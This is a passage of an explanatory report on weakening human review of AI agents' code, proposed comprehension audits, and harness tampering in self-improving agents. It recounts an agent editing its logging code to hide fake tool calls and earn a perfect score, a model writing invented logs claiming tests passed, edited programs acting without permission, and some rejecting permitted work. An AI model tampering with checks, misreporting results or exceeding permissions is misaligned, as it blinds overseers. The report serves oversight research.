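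Comments per line fell more steeply than comments per change. In the same data for the first two groups, reviewers wrote about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.10 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 640 over the same period, which explains most of the fall per line. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to discuss. Still, a reviewer who writes fewer comments on a change nearly twice the size has probably examined each part of it less closely.

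Whether AI-assisted changes have a lower review rate depends on the averaging method. When every pull request counts equally, their rate is lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points over the nine months. When repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors, the gap disappears. In June 2026, the weighted rates were 78.1% with AI and 78.2% without.

The overall review rate depends on whether projects are weighted by changes or by contributors. In an invented example, Project A has 10 contributors, merges 900 AI-assisted changes and reviews 60% of them. Project B has 90 contributors, merges 100 and reviews 90%. People reviewed 630 of the 1,000 changes, or 63%, but the average weighted by contributors is 87%. The first figure is more useful for estimating how much unreviewed code is entering these projects, and the second for estimating the review rate in a typical contributor's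 project.

For the high-volume accounts, the fall to 20% also depends on which repositories are included. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, people reviewed about 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, slightly below the early 2024 level. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from repositories that became active later. But these accounts' share of merged pull requests also grew, from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, so even a constant review rate would have left more code unreviewed.

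### Agent changes that receive more attention

When people do review an agent's change, they sometimes give it more attention than a human's. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments after the June 2025 announcement and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They were no less likely to get a human reviewer. The decline in human review at that company therefore affected human-written code as well as agents' work.

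Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite a similar result from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations. People went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds might mean that people scrutinised the AI-generated code more closely or that it needed more correction.

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries. The respondents didn't reject changes just because AI wrote them. They were more willing to spend time on a change that was limited in scope and came with an explanation of its purpose and evidence beyond the automatic tests. They also wanted a person to answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. If these were missing, respondents said they might postpone the review or reject the change. These are stated preferences, and reviewers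 may behave differently when they have many requests waiting.

Some projects have set rules for AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories had a policy on AI. Of those, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. Such rules move some of the work back to contributors, who have to understand and test a change before asking a maintainer to read it. They do little for a company where the same people write and review the changes.

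### Where the decline is established

The evidence that human review declined is strongest for the company in He's study, where review covered a smaller share of changes and became less detailed. Other companies that increase their output without adding reviewers should expect similar pressure, although this company's unlimited tool budget and public target make it a poor guide to the size of the effect. In open-source AI projects, reviewers comment less per line on most contributors' changes, but they don't clearly review fewer of them. Accounts with hundreds of merges get much less review, and their growing share of the work is more concerning than the fall in their own review rate. There is no good evidence that projects generally review agents' changes less often than comparable human ones.

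In all these figures, an edit to an agent's instructions counts the same as any other change. But if an overloaded reviewer skips a pull request that changes the instructions so the agent runs fewer tests, the agent's later changes will reach the same reviewer with less testing.

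## Approval without understanding, and proposals to test reviewers' understanding

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can approve a change without knowing what it does. Suppose that an AI company trains its model on two collections of text. One comes from the web, and the other consists of short conversations in which an assistant refuses dangerous requests, so that the model learns to refuse them too. An agent proposes this invented change to the program that prepares the data:

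```diff
--- a/pipeline/prepare.py
+++ b/pipeline/prepare.py
@@ -20,4 +20,5 @@
 def prepare():
     docs = load("web_text")
     docs = docs + load("refusal_examples")
+    docs = drop_near_duplicates(docs, similarity=0.9)
     return shuffle(docs)
```

The new line deletes any document that closely resembles another one. Repeated text wastes computing time, so removing it is standard practice, and a reviewer would probably approve. But the refusal examples use a few stock replies and closely resemble each other, so the line also deletes most of them. The resulting model may help with requests it should refuse. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what the refusal examples look like and work out how the line will affect them.

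### Automation bias, lost skill and missing reasons

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines automation bias as the human tendency to rely too much on the output of AI. Good experience with an agent can lead to this bias. If 98 of an agent's last 100 changes were sound, a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right, and careful reading will seldom seem worth the effort. The reviewer then approves the rare bad change as quickly as the rest.

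Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge changes. Bodkin and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a job can make it harder to oversee. The machine does the routine work, while a person monitors it and handles the unusual cases. But people stay in practice by doing routine work, so the person becomes less prepared for the hardest cases. An engineer who no longer builds training pipelines could similarly forget where they tend to break.

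The reviewer of an agent's change also lacks the reasoning that produced it. Someone who writes a filter by hand will probably try a few settings and look at what each one removes, and may notice the missing refusals. A reviewer sees only the finished line and can ask the agent to explain it, but a plausible explanation can make a bad change easier to approve.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on Claude Code's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the checking model so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the check did worse when it could read those messages and the output of the agent's tools. Human reviewers may be just as easy to persuade.

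### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post reported 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

Most commands are safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who rejects it.

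Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if they approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

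Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make the automatic check the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention declines during a session, although the testers who completed 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. They also see far fewer plans than commands.

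### Learning a library with and without AI

Reviewers also need to have learned the relevant skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. All of them had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions.

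The participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Afterwards they took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts, but not writing code.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. They also report the effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores $s$:

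$$d = \frac{\bar x_{\text{no AI}} - \bar x_{\text{AI}}}{s} = 0.738.$$

If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the AI group would outscore a random member of the group without AI about 30% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was largest for finding errors and smallest for reading code. This may be because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them. The result is mixed for reviewers, because reading code and recognizing when it is wrong are both large parts of their job.

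Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| They asked questions at first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| They repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
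| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| They asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| It wrote code, then they asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The pattern in the last row is encouraging because it resembles good review, but only two participants followed it. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

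Other trials had mostly similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, describes work by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants. AI help improved their immediate performance but harmed their later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a smaller trial by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what people learned.

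None of this directly tests experienced reviewers. Shen and Tamkin measured what people failed to learn in about an hour, which is different from losing a skill over years. They expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents leave people less to do. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Duplicate code and calm reviewers

Reviewers can also miss faults that only someone familiar with the rest of the project would recognize. For example, an agent may overlook or ignore an existing function for converting dates and write a second one. Both may work, but someone could later fix a bug in one and leave it in the other. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such duplicates in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project for building agents.

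They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers, $\mathbf v$, so that functions doing similar work get similar lists. They then compared every new function $f$ in a pull request with every existing function $g$, and scored the pull request $P$ by its closest match:

$$\text{MRS}(P) = \max_{f \in \text{new}}\;\max_{g \in \text{existing}}\;\cos\big(\mathbf v(f), \mathbf v(g)\big).$$

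The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. This is good evidence of a difference in that project, but it doesn't mean that agents duplicated 28.7% of their code. A maximum tends to rise with the number of functions in a change, so some of the difference could come from agents adding more functions per change.

Huang and colleagues then used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on a broader set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so duplicates build up unnoticed.

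Their data doesn't establish this. They measured emotions mostly in other projects and didn't check whether reviewers had overlooked particular duplicates. People may also be calmer with a program than with a colleague, especially if their comment is just a command to fix a test. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), a comparison of five agents, found that pull requests from four of them drew more comments on average than people's did.

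There is better evidence that duplication can grow as agents build on their own work. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents worked through a series of requests in the same codebase. They found nearly all of their relevant earlier code on each request, but their reuse rate fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. A reviewer who sees one diff at a time could easily miss this.

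### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield want AI companies to test understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research have to explain it to independent experts. Their proposal builds on one by Lin and colleagues for minimum levels of human understanding, but adds a rule that work stops if people fall below those levels. No company has tried the audits yet.

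The auditors first spend about two weeks learning the company's systems. They then follow its code changes, experiments and release plans, and select a contribution to audit. A contribution is a unit of work with a common purpose, such as a new dataset or a change to training, and may include hundreds of pull requests. Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team producing much more code with fewer review comments.

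The auditors study the code and records without telling the team. If they decide to go ahead, they call a meeting at short notice, so that people can't learn in a few days what they should have known when they approved the work. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Contributors may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or answer questions. The auditors follow up on vague answers.

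The required depth depends on the subject:

| Depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, the behaviour of the code, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row is included because nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, and the audit doesn't require explanations beyond current knowledge. Each important aspect needs at least one contributor who can explain it, but no contributor has to know everything.

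A contribution can pass, pass on the condition that the team fills certain gaps by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the company has to stop developing the contribution and pause the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use. An executive becomes responsible for the remedy, and the auditors check it before work resumes. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and has to roll back the affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals aren't supposed to suffer for a failure, because people who fear punishment are more likely to hide what they don't know.

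### An invented audit of the training pipeline

Suppose the filter at the start of this section was part of a larger rewrite. Agents rebuilt the company's data preparation in 60 pull requests over six weeks. A colleague approved every one, the tests passed, and training now costs 8% less. The auditors choose the rewrite because every future model will depend on it.

The team lead explains why they remove duplicates and how they chose a similarity threshold of 0.9. An auditor asks which data the filter covers, and the lead says it covers only the web text. The auditor asks to see this in the code. An engineer opens the file and finds that the filter runs after the refusal examples are added to the data, and nobody can say how many of those examples are left.

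| Subject | What the team could explain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The purpose of the filter and the choice of 0.9 | Pass |
| Behaviour of the code | Wrong about which data the filter covers | Failure |
| Process | Who made each decision, and why | Pass |
| Main findings | The 8% saving and how they measured it | Pass |
| Analysis of results | They saw refusals fall slightly and assumed it was chance, but know what they left unchecked | Pass, with advice |

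The rewrite fails overall because the gap affects a central part of the work. The company stops changing the pipeline and holds back any model trained on its output. The team counts the refusals and finds 2,100 left out of 40,000. It moves the filter to run before the refusals are loaded and retrains the affected model. At a shorter second meeting, the engineers show that they understand what went wrong, and the auditors lift the restrictions.

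The last row of the table follows the proposal, though it may seem too generous. In one of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional examples, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result, reports only the second run and admits that he can't justify excluding the first. The team passes because the engineer understands the weakness once the auditors point it out. A pass therefore means that people can explain their work, which may still be poor.

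### Cost, sampling and ways to cheat

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff's time, or roughly 52 hours per audit. That is a small amount of time for a large AI company. But the estimate leaves out the time staff would spend keeping up with their agents' work to pass the audits, and this could be much larger. Anyone who thinks this time is well spent will see it as the main benefit of the audits.

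The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a share $f$ of contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. Even if all 22 audits in the pilot passed, that would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 13%. The audits can detect a general loss of understanding but not most individual faults. Auditing might still influence work that isn't audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

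Short notice of an audit makes cramming harder, but teams could prepare in other ways. A company might appoint one person per team to study everything the agents produce and answer the auditors' questions. This would satisfy the rule that someone must understand each aspect, and it might be a sensible way to organize the work, but it would be much less useful if that person had no part in approving changes. Auditors are supposed to look for evidence that the understanding existed at the time of approval, but design notes may not show this, because an agent can easily write convincing ones for people who never read them.

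Good auditors are also hard to find, because they need to know as much as the researchers they question, and few such people work outside the companies. An audit firm with only a handful of possible customers has a strong reason not to upset them. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would help, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Audits would be more independent if they were mandatory and the company couldn't choose the firm. Bodkin and colleagues also want two auditors in the pilot to grade separately and agree at least 90% of the time, since a company won't accept a halt that depends on who asked the questions.

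### The case for reading less code

Many engineers think this effort should instead go into specifying precisely what people want, building tests that detect when they don't get it, and making mistakes quick to undo. Programmers already trust compilers to produce machine code that almost nobody reads. The Claude Code team's risk-based approvals partly follow this approach, and Boris Cherny describes a further stage in which people steer hundreds or thousands of agents by intent and look only at exceptions. Some researchers already work in a similar way. Bodkin and colleagues quote a warning from OpenAI's Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

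The experiments above partly support this view. People caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automatic check did much better on the same commands. Users also engage more with plans than with individual commands, so a company may get more useful judgement by asking them about the plan.

Strong tests can make detailed understanding unnecessary. When Claude translated Bun into Rust, for example, reviewers would have gained little from understanding each line of the new code where the existing tests were thorough. An oral exam on the translation should concentrate on whatever the tests didn't cover.

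The training pipeline is different because all its tests could pass even after the refusal examples had been removed from the data. A specification might not have helped either. The agent followed a clear instruction, "Remove near-duplicates from the training data." A better instruction would have exempted the refusal examples, but only someone who already understood the problem would have written it. Rollback is also slow and expensive because the company has to retrain the model, and it works only if someone notices the fault.

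Understanding matters most where tests are weak and mistakes are hard to see or reverse. The people responsible need to know which data a filter touches, what the tests leave out and what would make them stop, but they don't always need to have read every line. A team could learn much of this from plans, experiments and good questions, and an audit could test that knowledge without asking who had read the diff.

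### What Article 14 and the IDAIS statement ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in recruitment and education. Its first paragraph, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Its fourth paragraph, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations and remain aware of automation bias.

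Article 14 doesn't generally require a reviewer to understand an agent's pull request, because editing software doesn't by itself make a coding agent high-risk. The article could matter if a company sells a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. Even then, the duty concerns the people who oversee the system in use, not the developers a comprehension audit tests.

Making people aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy for it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses too much on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, a reminder about automation bias would not have reduced the number of requests that testers had to answer.

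The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from several countries, issued a statement after a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Under the statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, AI systems should be able to copy or improve themselves only with "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and the creation of new systems with similar or greater abilities. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that developers of the most advanced AI must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems won't cross such lines, though neither statement is law.

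Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing unless the person understands what they approve. The Beijing text doesn't explicitly require this understanding, or say how often a person has to approve. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote itself over 80 iterations, with automatic tests determining which versions to keep. If permission to start such a run counts as approval of every change made during it, a person can approve 80 rounds of changes before any of them exist.

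## Tampering that survives through generations of accepted changes

Even if nobody approves each round of a self-modifying run, someone can still read the changes afterwards. Researchers caught a well-documented case of tampering this way. It began with a fault in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. When a session grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these invented logs stayed in the agent's context, so the agent carried on as if its changes had passed.

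### A perfect score after two edits

Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a fix for invented tool calls. The harness wrote markers into its log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to two points, one for avoiding invented calls and one for using tools every time it called the model.

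In 150 iterations, the best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the recording of tool calls and learned to delete invented ones from the model's text. Another agent, number 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second included this edit to the logging code, shortened here:

```diff
-    log.append({TOOL_USED_MARKER: name})
-    log.append({TOOL_RESULT_MARKER: result})
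+    # Use structured format instead of text markers
+    log.append({"tool_invocation": {"name": name, "result": result}})
```

The agent had instructions not to change the markers. But the comment makes the edit look like a cleanup, and the new log still contains the name and result of each tool call, so a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might well approve it. Without the markers, the checking function could not detect invented calls, so they no longer lowered the score.

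Sakana AI credits the readable lineage for the quick discovery. The archive connected the perfect score to just two diffs, and the researchers recognized the markers because they had added them themselves. It would have been much harder to find an edit from 50 versions earlier that raised the score by a point or two. The researchers had also hidden the checking functions from the agents, which made this kind of cheating less frequent but didn't prevent it.

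### What a single diff leaves out

A fault from an earlier version is usually outside the latest diff, or among the unmarked lines that reviewers take for granted.

Suppose an agent edits its test tool at iteration 5 so that timed-out tests no longer count as failures. The reviewer accepts this because slow tests have been causing false alarms. At iteration 30, the agent proposes to make three attempts at each task and submit the one with the fewest failed tests. This is a sensible idea, and the diff doesn't include the test tool. But together the two edits make the agent favour code that never finishes running.

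Acceptance tests can miss an inherited fault too, because they usually compare a new version with its parent. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the true scores of the parent and the child. If both inherit a fault that adds $b$ to any recorded score, the difference between the recorded scores is

$$(T_1 + b) - (T_0 + b) = T_1 - T_0.$$

The test correctly measures whether the child is better than its parent, so it can't detect the fault. A reviewer could instead compare the current version with the first one. That diff would include the edit from iteration 5, but after 80 iterations it might also include thousands of other lines.

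### Five roles and seven obligations

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues looked for such faults systematically, auditing all the edits an agent makes in one iteration as a single change. In their opening example, two lines in a mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

They classify each fault by the part of the improvement loop where it occurs, which they call its functional role:

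- Execution: loading, configuring and running a version of the agent.
- Evaluation: turning its output into scores or judgements.
- Selection: deciding which versions to keep.
- Recording: writing down versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation: passing versions, records or memories on to later iterations.

They also classify it by the obligation it breaks. The examples in this table are invented:

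| Obligation | What has to be true | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | The harness counts tests that started as tests that passed |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The saved score differs from the calculated one |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its required procedure | The harness retries failed tasks although the rules allow one attempt |
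| Authorization and access | Actions stay within the permitted limits | The agent reads the held-out answers |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their required contents | An edit alters a test that should stay fixed |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version, run and source | A child's record contains its parent's score |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | The average leaves out tasks that crashed |

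Agent 114's edit belongs under the recording obligation, but it arguably breaks others too, since it removed protected markers and left the log incomplete.

Under this scheme, a careless bug that saves the wrong score counts as harness tampering, just as deliberate fraud does, because intent doesn't matter. An auditor can therefore decide each case from the code alone, but the word "tampering" sounds worse than much of what it covers. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, and a high rate of harness tampering would not contradict that finding.

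### Planted faults and matched controls

Real harness changes aren't labeled to show which edits are faulty, so Wang and colleagues planted faults themselves. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better sequences of model calls. GPT-5.6 Sol then added one to five pairs of edits to each change. In every pair, one edit breaks a particular obligation, and the other serves the same apparent purpose in the same place without breaking it. For example, the valid edit might divide the total score by the number of tasks, while the tampered one divides it by the number of tasks that finished, so crashes no longer lower the average.

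Because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both edits, an auditor can't succeed just by recognizing that model's style. The results might still overstate the ability of auditors from the same family, which may more easily spot the kinds of fault a related model plants.

The auditors took two tests. In classification, they saw the whole change and the original code, and had to decide whether particular lines were tampered. In localization, they had to find the tampered lines themselves. These are the results for some of them:

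| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Planted faults located | Benign controls flagged | Cost of localization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |
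| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | |

The small Qwen model located nearly as many faults as Claude Opus 5, but only because it flagged almost everything. Gemini 3.7 Flash missed three quarters of the faults but hardly ever flagged a legitimate edit.

Auditors also had trouble explaining what was wrong. In the localization test, no prompted auditor named the right functional role for more than 53.3% of the planted faults, or the right obligation for more than 61.3%, counting missed faults as errors. So a person may receive a correct warning with the wrong reason for it.

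### What the auditor flagged in published runs

Wang and colleagues then ran GPT-5.6 Luna, which was cheap and fairly accurate, on the published records of five systems. Four of the systems are self-improving. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that doesn't evolve its own harness, though its agents can change their workspace and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
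|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

For the last column, the researchers traced each best agent back through its parents, counted the findings introduced in that lineage, and averaged the counts over runs. They couldn't do this for ADAS because its records don't link parents to children. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final agents after 80 to 100 iterations. Runs of up to 20 iterations accumulated few findings, and some of AFlow's best agents had none. The persistence of early findings in the longer runs suggests that selection doesn't reliably remove early faults, but a false alarm about an early edit would also count against every descendant.

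The kinds of finding differed between systems. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation, and half were breaches of procedural integrity. Execution was the most common role in ADAS, at 42% of findings, and almost half of AFlow's findings concerned provenance. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording. Agent 114's edit to the log was also made in that system, but in a separate experiment. An auditor that looked only for false scores would therefore miss much of what Luna flagged.

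In the main HyperAgents experiments, agents couldn't edit the official evaluator, so the HyperAgents figure doesn't mean that the published scores were inflated. The evaluation findings presumably concern measurements inside the agents' own program, where a fault could still mislead later generations about which changes had worked.

### How many findings could be false alarms

Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign controls. That seems low, but one harness change can contain many edits, and a single false alarm is enough to put the whole iteration in the first column of the table. If a change has $n$ benign edits and Luna errs on each independently, the probability of at least one false alarm is

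$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^n.$$

With ten edits, this is about 48%. So nearly half of all clean changes of that size would count as tampered.

False alarms alone could produce any of the five rates if the changes were large enough. They would produce AFlow's rate at about 3 benign edits per change, ScientistOne's at 5, the Darwin Gödel Machine's at 15, HyperAgents' at 20 and ADAS's at 29. Systems that make larger changes would then appear to tamper more often, even if none of them tampered.

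The number of findings per iteration has the same problem. Let $q$ be the share of edits that Luna flags, $r$ the share of tampered edits it catches and $f$ the share of benign edits it flags. A rough estimate of the share that are really tampered is

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

The Darwin Gödel Machine had 1.18 findings per iteration. If a typical change contains 5 edits, $q$ is 23.6% and about 25% of edits are tampered with. If it contains 20, $q$ is 5.9%, which is below the false-alarm rate and so gives no reason to think that any edits are tampered with.

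The results for ADAS don't fit independent false alarms very well. If the false alarms were independent and each change contained 18 benign edits, Luna would raise about 1.1 per iteration, close to the reported 1.12, but only 69% of iterations would have any, not 84.6%. The findings are spread more evenly than chance would predict, so Luna may have flagged the same feature repeatedly. That feature could be a real fault or a harmless pattern that Luna wrongly flags.

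It also matters how common tampering is. The probability that a flagged edit is really tampered is

$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 1% of edits are tampered with, only about 11% of Luna's flags are correct. If 10% are, the figure rises to 57%. Luna's performance is the same in both cases, but a person checking its flags would deal mostly with false alarms in the first.

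All these calculations assume that Luna flags ordinary edits as often as the benign controls, which may be wrong. The controls are in places where tampering would also be possible, such as code that calculates or saves a score. Many ordinary edits only fix a typo or reword a prompt, and Luna may flag them less often. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the controls to respect the obligations, while real agents write messier code that may look suspicious without being wrong. The 6.3% doesn't settle this, because it counts only flags on planted controls. Flags on the surrounding original edits weren't scored, since nobody knew which of those edits were faulty. Errors within a change may also not be independent, because an auditor that misunderstands one function could flag several edits to it.

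Wang and colleagues manually inspected a sample of Luna's predictions on real changes to see whether its performance carried over. The main paper doesn't give the share of these predictions that held up and refers readers to the supplementary materials. That share matters most here because it would apply directly to the published runs. Without it, the rates are better evidence of how many iterations deserve a second look than of how many contain tampering.

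If a second audit with Gemini 3.7 Flash also found tampering in a large share of iterations, false alarms would be a much less plausible explanation for the first audit's findings. The model located only 24.8% of planted faults, but with its 0.2% false-alarm rate, it would flag just 2% of clean changes with ten edits.

### Edits that become unsafe after acceptance

An edit that was safe when a reviewer accepted it can also become dangerous later because the rules around it change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* tested this with programs that need permission before they act.

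Language models edited these programs to reduce their running costs without weakening any safety rule. Checking with the service whether an action was permitted cost 12 units, while looking up the version number of a permission token cost only 1. A program could reduce its costs by storing the answer and checking again only when the version number changed. Programs that did this passed all the initial tests.

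After four generations, the researchers introduced new ways for a permission to end. In one, a token depended on another permission above it, and someone could revoke that permission without changing the token's own version number. A program that relied on the version number would then keep acting without permission. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to reject permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original programs also stayed correct, because they checked with the service every time.

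A reviewer of the original edit couldn't have tested it against a rule that didn't exist yet. At best, they might have asked whether a permission could end without a new version number and left a note to check again if the service changed.

#### Old scores and old versions

Repairing the programs was easy, but getting a system to use the repairs was harder. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories with archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. When selection relied on scores from before the rule change, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use through iteration 100. In all 22 cases, the archive contained a correct alternative, but the unsafe program had the higher stored score.

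The researchers then recalculated the scores under the new rule and compared the two approaches over 60 edits. The number of unsafe programs fell from 22 to 0 on the original tests, and from 25 to 3 on new combinations of events. Recalculating the scores solved most of the problem, but it couldn't reveal faults that the tests didn't cover.

In the experiment with 72 histories, rolling back to the last approved version would often have installed another faulty program. The most recent version that had passed the old tests was unsafe under the new rule in 20 histories and made other errors in another 15. Rechecking archived programs before running them prevented the unsafe choices on the original tests but required about 23% more testing. The programs still cost 36.4% less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of the tests.

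#### What runs while a repair is under way

Zhang and colleagues also tested the usual rule of keeping the current version when no candidate passes, using 42 programs that had already failed. In 14 cases, six with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. In those 14 cases, the usual rule always left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program was always safe.

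Repairs also worked better from the original program than from the faulty one. After six generations of revising the faulty programs, the models that had produced the 42 failures left 14 unsafe. Only one remained unsafe when they started each new attempt from the original program. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder and small for the stronger editors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weaker models seem to have more trouble recognizing a bad assumption once it is part of the code.

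These experiments had advantages that real projects often lack. The original programs were correct, the rules were explicit, and the tests could detect exactly when a program had acted without permission. Returning to the first version offers much less protection if a team doesn't know that version was safe.

### Safety lost through memory, tools and workflows

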